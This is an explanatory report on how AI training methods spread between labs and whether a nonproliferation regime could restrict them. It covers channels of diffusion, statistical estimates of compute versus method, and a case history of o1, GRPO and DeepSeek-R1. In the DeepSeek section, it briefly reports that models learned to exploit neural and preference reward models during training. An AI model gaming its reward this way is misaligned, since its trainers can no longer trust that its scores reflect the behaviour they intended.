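# How AI training methods spread between labs, and whether a nonproliferation regime could restrict them

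## Algorithmic insights and the ways they move between labs

An algorithmic insight is a technique or piece of design know-how that makes AI systems more capable or cheaper to build. Companies that train AI models develop these insights through their own experiments and get them from one another through published papers, conferences, hiring, guesswork about a rival's product, and theft. Governments have a stake in how fast insights move between companies, but their efforts to keep dangerous AI from spreading deal mainly with computer chips and, more recently, finished models.

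A modern AI model is a large file of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them. Making one takes compute, data, algorithms and skilled people. Compute means specialised chips and the arithmetic they perform, which developers count in floating-point operations (FLOP). Data is the text, code, images and worked problems the model learns from. Algorithms are the methods used, such as the layout of the network and the rule for adjusting the weights after each batch of data. The people invent these methods, write the code and fix training runs that go wrong.

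A better algorithm lets a lab reach the same ability with fewer chips, but the lab needs chips to find that algorithm. Tadepalli (2026) writes in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that researchers need compute to find out which of their ideas work, and that without researchers there is nothing worth running on it. "Skilled people" is also becoming a slightly dated name for the fourth input. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that AI systems have begun to automate more of the process of building their successors.

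### What counts as an insight

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a 2026 study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, defines algorithmic insights as novel techniques, methods or design know-how that materially improve the efficiency, performance or deployability of AI systems. The definition covers both the idea and its working implementation, but not chips, raw data or model weights. It also excludes public knowledge, such as backpropagation (the standard way of working out how to adjust each weight), unless a company has built it into something proprietary. The study sorts insights by the stage of a model's life at which they apply.

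The first stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict enormous quantities of text. One pretraining insight concerns how to divide a fixed amount of compute between model size and training text. The compute for a run grows roughly with the number of weights multiplied by the amount of text, so a lab that doubles the size of its model must halve the text it trains on. In 2020 researchers published formulas, known as scaling laws, that favoured large models. In 2022 another group found that labs could get a better model from the same compute by using fewer weights and more text than they had been. This is known as the Chinchilla result, after the model that demonstrated it. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* treats it as the correction of a mistake in settings that everyone had assumed were about right.

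Post-training comes next. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes how reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, teaches a pretrained model to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful assistant. The classic insight at this stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer. The lab then trains the main model to produce answers that score well, which teaches it to follow instructions rather than merely continue text.

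Inference means running the finished model. As the model writes an answer, it keeps a record of the words so far in the chip's memory. On a server handling many users, the length of each answer is unknown in advance. PagedAttention manages the record in small pages, much as an operating system manages a computer's memory, so one chip can serve more people at once. This lowers the cost of using the model without changing its abilities.

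These categories overlap. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list chain-of-thought prompting (getting a model to write out intermediate steps before it answers) under inference in their definition and under post-training in their appendix. An insight's cost affects who can use it more than its category does. Changing how a lab pretrains a model means paying for another pretraining run, whereas a prompting technique costs almost nothing to try.

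### What an insight gives its holder that weights do not

Someone who steals a weight file and has the chips to run it has a working model, which they can adapt to new uses without doing original research. But they have only that model, and it becomes outdated. An algorithmic insight can improve every model its holder trains afterwards, though it doesn't give them a model to run. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use RLHF as an example. Someone who had obtained the method before its publication would not have gained a deployable model, but they could have used it to make each generation of language models they trained much more usable.

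That benefit goes to people who can act on it. A training recipe is worth little to a group without the compute, data and engineers to use it, although the group might still sell it to somebody better equipped. Among groups that can use an insight, the one with more chips will often gain more, because many innovations are scale-dependent: they help little, or even do harm, in small training runs and help a great deal in large ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A mixture-of-experts design, which uses only part of the network for each piece of text, might be 1.1 times as efficient as an ordinary design at 10^20 FLOP and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. Real estimates show a similar spread between methods. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* puts the gain from the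 transformer, the network design behind current language models, at 10 to 50 times at large scale, but finds no gain in training efficiency from multi-query attention, another well-known design change.

A small team can apply a fine-tuning or prompting technique to an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, without paying for pretraining. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues single out post-training and inference insights for this reason. They also note that access to a model's weights can reveal some of the innovations used to build it, so stealing the weights may also expose some of the lab's methods.

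### What makes an insight easy or hard to contain

Size is the most obvious factor in how easily a method moves between labs. A tuning trick may take a few sentences to explain, whereas a custom training pipeline can run to tens of thousands of lines of code, too much for anyone to memorize. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025 that many of the industry's secrets are small: "there are $100 million secrets that are a few lines of code" (transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*).

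Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong correlation between how valuable an insight is and how much information it takes to convey. Participants in their workshop thought that something as important as the transformer's attention mechanism could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. The evidence is expert judgement and one example, though the example is hard to dismiss. Nobody has measured the relationship across a sample of insights.

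An insight is also harder to keep secret when more people need it. A small research team can keep some methods to itself, but many are useless until the engineers who run the training clusters have them, and each additional person is another laptop to hack and another potential hire for a competitor. The same recipe is also commonly held in several forms, including source code, design documents, slides for executives and the memories of staff. Each can leak in a different way, so locking down the code does not protect the slides. Weights are simpler to protect in this respect because a lab can keep them on guarded servers and forbid copies on personal machines.

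Some insights are visible from outside the lab. A reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, reveals the concept behind it but not the training method. A rival lab that sees one still has to work out how to make its own, but it now knows that this can be done, which is useful when experiments are expensive. Other insights, such as a subtle change to the training procedure, may leave no trace that a customer could detect.

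The remaining two properties in the RAND study relate more to how much an insight is worth to whoever obtains it. Transferability is how easily a method carries over to other models, chips and tasks. A method that works only on one company's hardware is a poor target for theft. Shelf life is how long an insight gives its holder an advantage, which ranges from weeks to years. Even if a lab keeps an insight secret, it can lose the advantage when a better method replaces it or another group independently rediscovers it.

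### The channels

Publication is the most open route, since a paper or a release of code gives the method to anyone who can read it. It most helps those in what *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) calls a "Goldilocks zone", who can apply a piece of knowledge but would not have discovered it themselves. Frontier labs, the companies working at or near the highest current level of AI capability, have since become more guarded. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, and described the aim as removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

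Researchers share details at conferences and in informal conversation that their papers leave out. A researcher who lets slip that an approach failed, or that it worked only above a certain size, can spare a competitor a series of experiments without handing over any document.

Employees take algorithmic insights with them when they change labs. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) judged, in a footnote and without supporting data, that efficiency improvements were spreading primarily this way, as frontier developers were reluctant to share even basic details of their models. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) points out that non-disclosure agreements and trade secret law may limit the disclosure of specific information but do not stop employees from taking general methods and expertise to a new employer.

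Rivals can also reconstruct a method from hints such as a model's speed, its benchmark results, a line in a technical report, or the look of its outputs. A related shortcut is distillation, in which one model is trained on the outputs of another. This transfers abilities without necessarily revealing the method behind them.

Theft covers hacking, bribery, planted employees and departing staff who copy files. Amodei told the same audience that he was sure people were trying to steal algorithmic secrets and that "they may be succeeding", but he gave no example.

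### The recipe and the skill to make it work

A written description rarely covers the whole of a training method. Tacit knowledge is skill that people have but have not written down, and it usually spreads when they work together. In AI training, it might include knowing which of forty settings to check when a run becomes unstable, how far to trust a result from a small test model, or which steps in a published procedure matter and which are there out of habit. A competitor with the paper, or even the stolen code, may have none of this knowledge and may spend months recovering it.

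Economists have studied how knowledge moves between firms in other industries when workers change jobs. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) draws on earlier research into "learning by hiring", in which firms gained technological know-how by recruiting engineers from employers that already had it. It describes labour mobility as a central way that tacit knowledge moves between organisations. *AI Spillover is Different* (2025) observes that little is known about whether and how this happens with AI knowledge, even as Meta reportedly offered leading researchers packages worth $200 million to $500 million. Such offers could mean that a few people hold crucial knowledge, but they are equally consistent with a company paying for ideas that its recruits have not had yet.

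A single leak is enough to spread a training method if other labs can reproduce it from a written recipe. But if they also need practical skill, a leaked document does limited damage, and anyone hoping to slow the spread would need to watch the people who have that skill. Skill may be becoming less of a barrier, since an AI system that can write and debug training code could supply some of what a newcomer lacks.

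### Controls on chips and models, and the gap they leave

Governments have tools to control chips, which are physical objects from a few suppliers, and they have begun trying to control models. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person inside or outside the United States. Khawam (2026) reports in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic disabled both models worldwide because it could not verify each user's nationality in real time. The government later reversed its decision on Fable 5, according to the legal-affairs publication Lawfare.

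The main US export regulations exclude "published" information and "fundamental research", according to a Lawfare discussion of biological information, so a technique in a public paper can be shared anywhere. A company's proprietary information generally does not qualify for the exclusion, but that alone does not make it controlled.

Amodei's case for chip controls suggests that the gap might be tolerable. Even as the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls, he argued, more chips still produce a better model, so an adversary short of chips stays behind. That argument is about who leads, but a regime concerned with a fixed level of danger faces another problem, because the compute needed to reach that level keeps falling. It falls about threefold a year by the estimate Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use, and about sixfold by the estimate in Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*.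 A model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take 10^25 after roughly two years at the first rate, or fifteen months at the second. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, similarly warned that a regulatory threshold of 10^26 FLOP could miss capable models, and that the company now recommends one of 10^25.

Only those who have the better methods get the saving, so some writers want to control the methods too. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that governments and developers may need to restrict publication, especially of high-risk algorithmic secrets, and that protecting such secrets from theft has probably had less attention than protecting weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call the choice between spreading and controlling broad insights highly contested and do not take a side. A nonproliferation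 regime is a set of laws or agreements to stop a dangerous capability from reaching more actors. Whether it needs to cover ideas as well as chips and weights depends on how much those actors would gain from methods they lack, and on whether any rule could keep the methods from them for long enough to matter.

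## Statistical estimates of how much shared and private methods matter

Keeping a training method from a developer slows them down only if they would have built a better model with it. Researchers have tried to estimate from public data how much of the gap between models is due to compute and how much to technique. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) is the most direct attempt. It tests whether leading developers have proprietary techniques that matter, or whether their models do better mainly because they were trained with more compute.

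### Separating methods from scale

The study covers 809 language models that came out between October 2022 and March 2025. For each one, Mertens and colleagues recorded the score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge and reasoning. They calculated training compute with a standard approximation: six times the number of weights times the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training text. Then they fitted this equation:

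log-odds of score = constant + b × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + residual

The log-odds of a score p is ln(p / (1 − p)), so a rise from 90% to 95% counts for more than a rise from 50% to 55%. The period effect captures what improved for all developers across three periods of nine to twelve months each. The developer effect, the "secret sauce" of the title, captures what one company did better than others throughout. Ten well-known developers each have their own effect, and the rest are grouped by size into three categories. The residual is what remains for the individual model.

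The estimate of b is 0.79, which means that ten times the compute would raise a model's score from 30% to about 49%. The effect of methods can also be expressed as compute, because a period or developer effect of size d raises the score as much as multiplying compute by 10^(d/b). The effect for the last period is 0.69, so a developer in late 2024 needed 7.5 times less compute for a given score than one in early 2023. The midpoints of the two periods are about twenty months apart, so the compute needed fell about 3.5-fold a year.

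The 7.5-fold estimate is less reliable than it looks. All of the gain comes between the first and second periods, with no further improvement in the third. The same conversion gives only about 2.2-fold for the 122 models from major developers, which is not statistically distinguishable from no shared progress, but about 50-fold for the larger half of those models. "Shared" here means only that models improved at the same time. The regression would give the same result whether developers read the same papers, hired one another's staff or had the same idea separately.

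### Compute at the top, methods lower down

Compute, release date and developer are correlated, since later models tend to be larger and rich companies have more chips. The credit each factor gets therefore depends on the order in which a statistician adds them to the equation. Mertens and colleagues used a Shapley decomposition, which averages each factor's added explanatory power over every possible order. Compute accounts for 32% of the variation in scores across all 809 models, and for 45% among the major developers. Company effects account for 14–18% in those two samples, and for as much as 34% when the researchers split the major developers' models by size. Shared progress accounts for 3–10%. In the full sample, 47% of the variation remains unexplained.

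The headline finding is narrower and concerns only what raised the performance of the best model of the day. Meta's Llama 2 70B was the best in the first period, scoring 30.2%. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was the best in the last, scoring 84.6% with about 5,000 times the compute, by the study's figures. Mertens and colleagues attribute 77% of the first model's performance and 88% of the second's to compute, which they summarise as 80–90%. They also applied the decomposition to the smallest model from a major developer to pass a modest score of 15%. Between Google's Flan-UL2 and Nvidia's Minitron 4B, the compute needed for that score fell 50-fold. With small developers included, it fell nearly 8,000-fold.

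The table gives the contributions in log-odds. The middle column comes from a rerun that left out every closed model whose compute figure was an outside estimate.

| Component | Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Llama 2 70B to DeepSeek V3 | Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compute | +2.9 | +1.5 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Company effect | +0.3 | −0.3 | +0.8 |
| Model-specific | −1.3 | −0.7 | 0.0 |

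In the first column, compute contributes more than the whole rise of 2.5, because GPT-4.5 did worse for its size than Llama 2 had. In the last column, compute fell, and shared and company techniques made up the difference in roughly equal parts. If these figures are right, building the best model in the world requires chips above all, but technique helps a great deal in reaching last year's abilities on a small budget. A nonproliferation regime would mostly be concerned with people attempting the latter.

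### What a company effect contains

The gaps between developers look very large. In terms of the compute needed to reach the same score, Microsoft's effect converts to 60.5 times the efficiency of the small developers who serve as the baseline. Nvidia's converts to about 61 times, and DeepSeek's to only 2.3. The largest effects belong to companies whose models in the sample are mostly small.

The regression gives little information about OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies whose secrets people argue about. Their estimated effects convert to roughly tenfold and ninefold, but the standard errors are nearly as large as the effects, so neither is distinguishable from zero. Both companies have few models in the data, and Mertens and colleagues included them because of their prominence.

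A company effect may also include good datasets, engineering skill and "teacher models", according to Mertens and colleagues, so it does not measure secret methods alone. A small model that learns from a larger one's outputs looks very efficient because the compute count includes its own training but not the teacher's. Access to a strong teacher could explain some of the 61-fold gap.

Each company's effect is also fixed over the whole two and a half years. If a company had a useful insight six months before everyone else, the gain would barely change its estimated effect and would mostly end up in the residual. The company effects therefore provide some evidence about durable advantages but very little about short-lived ones, which may be more common.

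After allowing for compute, period and developer, a major developer's models at the 90th percentile turn compute into score 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. This spread is hard to reconcile with the idea that each company has a single recipe. Some of it must be specialisation, and some is probably luck. On a mathematics benchmark the gap widens to 186-fold, which suggests that some teams aimed at mathematics and others didn't. Noise also contributes, because most of the 809 models are adaptations of about 211 base models and carry their base model's token count.

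### Errors in the compute figures

Closed developers don't publish how much compute they use. For 16 models, Mertens and colleagues used parameter and token counts estimated by the website LifeArchitect.ai, and they acknowledge substantial uncertainty. There is now some reason to think that outside estimates tend to be too high for at least one company.

In December 2026 Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before any later training. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had been the main source of capability gains over the past few years. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. His colleague Sam McCandlish added that people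 tend to overestimate the compute behind Anthropic's models.

The regression study puts GPT-4.5's training compute at 10^27.6 FLOP, or about 4 × 10^27, in early 2025. According to Kaplan, some Claude models advanced the frontier the following year with less than a fortieth of that compute. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a fortyfold gain takes about two years, and the newer models were also much better. Either methods improved faster than the published rates, or the estimate for GPT-4.5 was too high, or both.

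If outsiders overstated every model's compute by the same factor, only the regression's constant would change. If they overstated compute by a factor of m for one company's models alone, the developer effect would absorb the error, and the company would look m times less efficient than it is. In the frontier decomposition, the compute row would then be too high by b × log₁₀(m), and the company row too low by the same amount. If OpenAI's compute were overstated tenfold, the corrected contributions to the rise from Llama 2 to GPT-4.5 would be 2.1 from compute and 1.1 from company technique, instead of 2.9 and 0.3. If it were overstated about sixteenfold, compute would contribute no more than shared and company techniques combined.

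A worse problem arises if people guess a closed model's compute partly from its performance, which is tempting when nothing else is public. Efficient models are then recorded as using more compute than they did, and b comes out too high. Purely random errors in the compute estimates instead lower b, which understates the effect of compute. Because the conversion divides by b, they also inflate both the 7.5 and the 61.

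One revised estimate gives some idea of how large real errors are. In a forum discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the commenter Vladimir Nesov halved his estimate of the hardware behind the Opus 4 models after Anthropic's disclosure, from about 50,000 chips' worth to 25,000. He also pointed out that the disclosure covered only "most" Claude models, so the largest ones could have exceeded 10^26. A twofold error would barely change the result for GPT-4.5. However, this is one careful amateur's revision for one family of models, and it isn't direct evidence about OpenAI.

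Mertens and colleagues say the rerun without estimated models confirms their findings, but it probably overstates the training compute of its frontier model, DeepSeek V3. The study puts V3 at 10^25.8 FLOP, about sixteen times the estimate of 4 × 10^24 that Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) cites for DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model built on V3. The likely cause is that the study's formula counted all 671 billion of V3's weights, although V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 37 billion of them for any given token. Entering all 671 billion produces the study's figure.

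With the lower figure and the same slope, compute's contribution to DeepSeek V3's advance falls from 1.5 to about 0.55. The two scores imply a total rise of 1.8, so compute explains less than a third of the improvement. (The study's table gives the total as 2.5, but its components add up to 1.2, so the table contains another error.) The check was meant to remove doubtful compute figures, but it depends on another one, and correcting that figure reverses the result. A refit with every mixture-of-experts model corrected might change the slope, but nobody has published one.

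### Reasoning models and the end of the data

Mertens and colleagues left ten reasoning models out of the main analysis because they had no data on the compute such models use at inference. With those models included, frontier progress depended less on scale, although compute remained the largest factor. The omission is important because reasoning was the biggest change in method during the period.

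Kaplan's figures show that counting only pretraining compute can miss large gains in capability. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, had a clearly worse pretraining loss than GPT-4.5 (0.902 against 0.876, where lower is better), but it scored 149 against 137 on the AECI, Anthropic's in-house index combining many benchmarks. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss as one another, but scored 130, 133 and 140.5. Those gains came after pretraining, from reinforcement learning, which also uses compute.

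The data also stop in March 2025. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined the losses that OpenAI published for 13 models and found that loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. The losses don't show whether OpenAI used more chips or better methods, but the faster decline makes a decomposition that ends in early 2025 an unreliable guide to late 2026.

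Kaplan has data that outsiders lack, but he works for a company that is campaigning over how regulators should measure models. Outsiders also can't rerun the regression on the charts that 机器之心 describes, because those charts plot loss and ability against date. Kaplan disputes that the FLOP used in a single training run shows how good the model is. He still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because labs need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

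That partly reconciles his view with that of Mertens and colleagues. A lab may use a lot of compute on experiments to find a better training method, but the regression counts only the compute for the final run, so the benefit shows up as secret sauce. Chips and methods are then not really competing explanations, because labs use chips to find methods, unless another lab can get the method without running the experiments.

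### How fast methods improve

In 2024 Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute a language model needed for a given ability fell about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, an average of roughly 2.5-fold a year.

A newer estimate is in Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which has the same lead author. The team placed 179 models on a single scale of ability by combining 38 benchmarks. They then assumed a simple relation:

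ability = k × ln(compute) + quality of methods

Finding k required models that differ in compute but share a recipe. The three families that qualified were Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models in each. Once k is known, any rise in ability beyond what extra compute predicts must come from methods. The figure of sixfold a year comes from this calculation.

The range of 1 to 50 is so wide that the method barely constrains the answer. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from k, which is estimated from only a dozen models. Using only the Llama 2 family gives an estimate of fourfold a year, while using only Llama 3.1 gives twentyfold, and the team could not explain why Llama 3.1 was so different. Tracking the most efficient models at each date instead of the most capable ones raises the central estimate to ninefold.

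They also estimated k from every model with a known compute figure, and the rate dropped to 2.7-fold. They had expected a drop because models with more compute tend to have newer methods too, so fitting one line to all of them attributes some of the methods' effect to compute. Mertens and colleagues also pool models with different recipes. Their period and developer effects remove only part of this bias, since methods also improve within a period and within a company. This is a second reason, besides errors in the compute data, to suspect that 80–90% is too high.

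*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an argument by Parker Whitfill that allowing for the link between scale and measured efficiency could instead cut the 22,000-fold estimate by about a factor of ten. Threefold to sixfold a year is a reasonable working range, though the true figure for a particular year could easily be well outside it.

### Gains that need scale

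All of these rates rest on the assumption that a better method is a fixed multiplier, worth the same to a university group as to OpenAI. To test this, Gundlach and colleagues removed the improvements from a small modern transformer one at a time and measured how much extra compute the weakened version needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, the improvements since the LSTM, the network design that transformers replaced, reduced it 7.9-fold at this small scale. Multiplying the individual gains gives 21.7-fold, so the improvements overlap, and adding up the benefits of separately measured methods will overstate what someone gains by acquiring them all.

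Then they trained transformers and LSTMs at a series of sizes. The transformer was about 8 times as efficient at reaching an easy target and 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one that took more compute. Extending the trend to 2017 compute budgets gives a factor of about 77. The gap grows because the transformer improves faster than the LSTM as compute increases. The gains from later refinements to the transformer barely changed with compute.

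Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 3,360-fold gain at 2023 budgets by combining their own results with estimates from other papers. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from the move from LSTMs to transformers and the Chinchilla correction to the balance between model size and training text. A major caveat is that their largest transformer had 29 million weights, and they extrapolated from there across many orders of magnitude.

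Google and DeepMind published both changes, so if the finding is roughly right, the largest gains on record came from methods anyone could read about. Gundlach and colleagues also conclude that algorithmic progress has favoured developers with more compute.

The regression by Mertens and colleagues cannot confirm or rule this out. They tested whether compute had become more valuable over time, as it would if newer methods helped mainly in large runs. The slope for compute rose from 0.64 in the first period to 0.80 in the last, but the estimates were too uncertain to treat the rise as evidence.

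Scale-dependence also makes the figures that companies quote harder to interpret. Davidson guesses that a lab works out its yearly gain by asking how much compute last year's methods would have needed to match this year's model. In his invented example, the new model took 3 × 10^25 FLOP and the old methods would have taken 10^26, so the lab reports roughly a threefold gain. If it had tested the new methods at last year's smaller budget, it would have found a 2.5-fold gain. He suspects that rumours of tenfold yearly gains come from calculations at the larger budget. An outsider who obtained those methods but had fewer chips would get the gain measured at the smaller budget, or less.

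### Whether copying closes a compute gap

Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to *Keeping up with the GPTs*. The essay concludes that a lab in MiniMax's or Zhipu's position probably couldn't make up the difference with better methods.

Its main argument is that if both sides gain equally from a trick, a tenfold gap in compute remains tenfold. Copying does run both ways. Engineers at rich labs read academic papers and can study open-weight models in detail, and researchers move between small and large labs. Poor labs may take bigger risks on unusual ideas because they have to economise, but rich labs can run more experiments and pay more for talent.

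Copying also takes time. Even a lab that understood a rival's method perfectly on the day of release would need perhaps three months for a new training run, and the rival would keep improving in the meantime. The essay's best evidence is that MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs. They could skip many of those experiments if they could learn what they needed by watching others. The essay also cites a finding from the economics of innovation that a firm's market value rises by 2–3% when others working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10%. The effect is real, but Epoch AI admits that it is hard to compare with a tenfold difference in chips.

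Distillation is the exception because it helps the follower more than the leader. The essay's guess is that it makes the gap several times smaller. Reasoning models show that an occasional breakthrough can be worth more than the usual improvements. The essay describes the evidence as limited and doesn't rule out a surprise.

Like Amodei's case for chip controls, this argument is about who leads. It doesn't address how soon those behind reach a given level of ability, so it doesn't show that leaks are harmless.

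### What an insight is worth in time

To estimate how much sooner a leaked method gets them there, it helps to convert savings in compute into time. The following calculation is an illustration and comes from none of the studies above. Suppose an insight lets its holder train a given model with k times less compute, and everyone else's methods improve g-fold a year without it. The others match the holder's present efficiency after t years, when g^t = k. Taking logarithms:

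t = ln k / ln g

| Saving from the insight | Methods improve threefold a year | Methods improve sixfold a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.2-fold | 2.0 months | 1.2 months |
| Twofold | 7.6 months | 4.6 months |
| Tenfold | 25 months | 15 months |

A twofold saving is large by the standards of Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, and keeping it secret gives a lab a lead of four to eight months. Holding back a whole collection of insights could give a longer lead, but the overlap between improvements limits how much longer. If progress is threefold a year, multiplying the individual gains together gives a 21.7-fold improvement, equivalent to a lead of 2.8 years, while the 7.9-fold improvement the researchers measured would give a lead of 1.9 years.

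The answer is very sensitive to g. If methods improve fiftyfold a year, the top of the range in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a twofold saving lasts about two months. At the bottom of the range, methods don't improve at all and the advantage never wears off. The formula also treats g as fixed, but successful secrecy would lower it, because part of each year's improvement comes from other people's insights. A regime that blocked many of those insights at once would slow outsiders' progress and make the advantage from each one last longer. But a rival with spare chips can avoid the wait by using k times the compute. The calculation also assumes that nobody else finds the insight in the meantime, which is a strong assumption for a good idea when competition is intense.

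## Case histories of methods rebuilt by other labs

How long a secret method stays valuable depends on how soon someone else finds it, and in a few cases public records show how long that took. Reasoning models are the best-documented case in AI. OpenAI announced its first one in September 2024 but kept the training method secret. Four months later, the Chinese lab DeepSeek released a comparable model and explained its training method.

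### What o1 revealed

OpenAI introduced the model, called o1, on 12 September 2024. Much of the announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), reported results. o1 ranked in the 89th percentile on competitive programming questions and scored among the top 500 US students on the AIME, a qualifying exam for the national mathematics olympiad. OpenAI said that a large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm had taught the model to use its chain of thought productively, and that the training needed relatively little data, but it did not disclose the algorithm, the reward or the training problems.

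Three of the researchers spoke about o1 the following month in a talk with the same title, OpenAI's *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024). They described a model that breaks problems into smaller steps and corrects its own errors. Competitors learned from this what behavior to aim for, but not how to train a model to produce it.

OpenAI also hid most of the evidence that o1 itself produced. *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, by the programmer Simon Willison, treats o1 as an extension of the older trick of asking a model to think step by step, but Willison pointed out at the time that users could not read the model's reasoning tokens. A rival therefore could not collect the reasoning and train on it directly, and had to make a model discover such reasoning for itself.

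### GRPO, step by step

DeepSeek already had a suitable algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) had introduced it in February 2024, seven months before o1.

The standard algorithm at the time, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network alongside the language model. This second network, called the critic or value model, predicts how well an answer will turn out, so the training program can tell whether a particular answer did better than expected. The critic is often as large as the model itself and takes up a great deal of memory. GRPO does without it by comparing several answers to the same question:

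1. The model writes a group of answers to one question.
2. A program scores each answer. In mathematics it can compare the final result with the known solution and give 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.
3. The program converts each score into an advantage, which measures how much better or worse the answer did than the rest of its group.
4. The program adjusts the model's weights to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

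The advantage of answer i is:

advantageᵢ = (rewardᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

If the model writes four answers and the first and last are correct, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 1, with a mean of 0.5. Each reward lies 0.5 from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5, and the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. If only the first answer is correct, the mean falls to 0.25 and the standard deviation to about 0.43. The correct answer then gets an advantage of +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.58. A correct answer therefore pushes the model harder on questions it rarely gets right.

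The fourth step has two safeguards against changing the model too much at once. For each answer, the training program tries to increase:

min(ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A) − β × D

A is the advantage, and ρ is the updated model's probability of giving the answer divided by its probability before the update. The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2, raising a correct answer's probability by more than 20% adds nothing further to the objective. D measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy, and β sets the penalty for drifting.

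Shao and colleagues tested GRPO on a model with 7 billion weights. Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 46.8% to 51.7%, and its score on grade-school problems rose from 82.9% to 88.2%. These gains were useful, but nobody would have predicted o1 from them. The survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) reports that the rewards came from a trained reward model rather than a simple check of the final answer. The algorithm later became the standard public method for training reasoning models, and it had been available to everyone, including OpenAI's other competitors, for months.

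### What DeepSeek disclosed

DeepSeek released its reasoning model, R1, in January 2025, with downloadable weights and a paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The paper's central experiment was training a preliminary model called R1-Zero. The researchers trained DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model they already had, with GRPO, without first showing it worked examples of reasoning. They rewarded it for correct answers, which a program checked by comparing them with the solution or running the model's code on test cases, and for putting its reasoning between designated markers.

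R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. It reached 86.7% when the researchers took the most common of several answers. The model's responses grew longer, although the training did not reward length, and it began to check its work and try other approaches.

The paper also reports that DeepSeek avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen models learn to exploit them during large-scale training. That warning may have been more useful to a competitor than the GRPO formula. A team that started from the February 2024 paper would naturally have scaled up the reward model too, and could have spent months working out why its results were disappointing.

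R1-Zero was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages, so DeepSeek used a longer process for R1 itself:

- Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning.
- Reinforcement learning with an added reward for keeping to one language.
- Another round of fine-tuning, on about 800,000 samples according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey that its authors have since updated. The samples combined the best of the model's own answers with material unrelated to reasoning.
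- A second stage of reinforcement learning that included human preferences. DeepSeek used the preference reward only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because using it for longer encouraged the model to exploit it.

The January paper described the rewards and the order of the stages but left out most of the numerical settings, which appeared in the fuller, peer-reviewed version that *Nature* published in September 2025. At each step of training R1-Zero, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, or about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 steps. For R1's first reinforcement learning stage, DeepSeek set the clipping limit ε to 10, where 0.2 is a common choice, so an answer could become up to eleven times as likely before clipping took effect. The researchers note that a lower limit cuts off learning from many tokens and makes the model worse, while a higher one can make training unstable.

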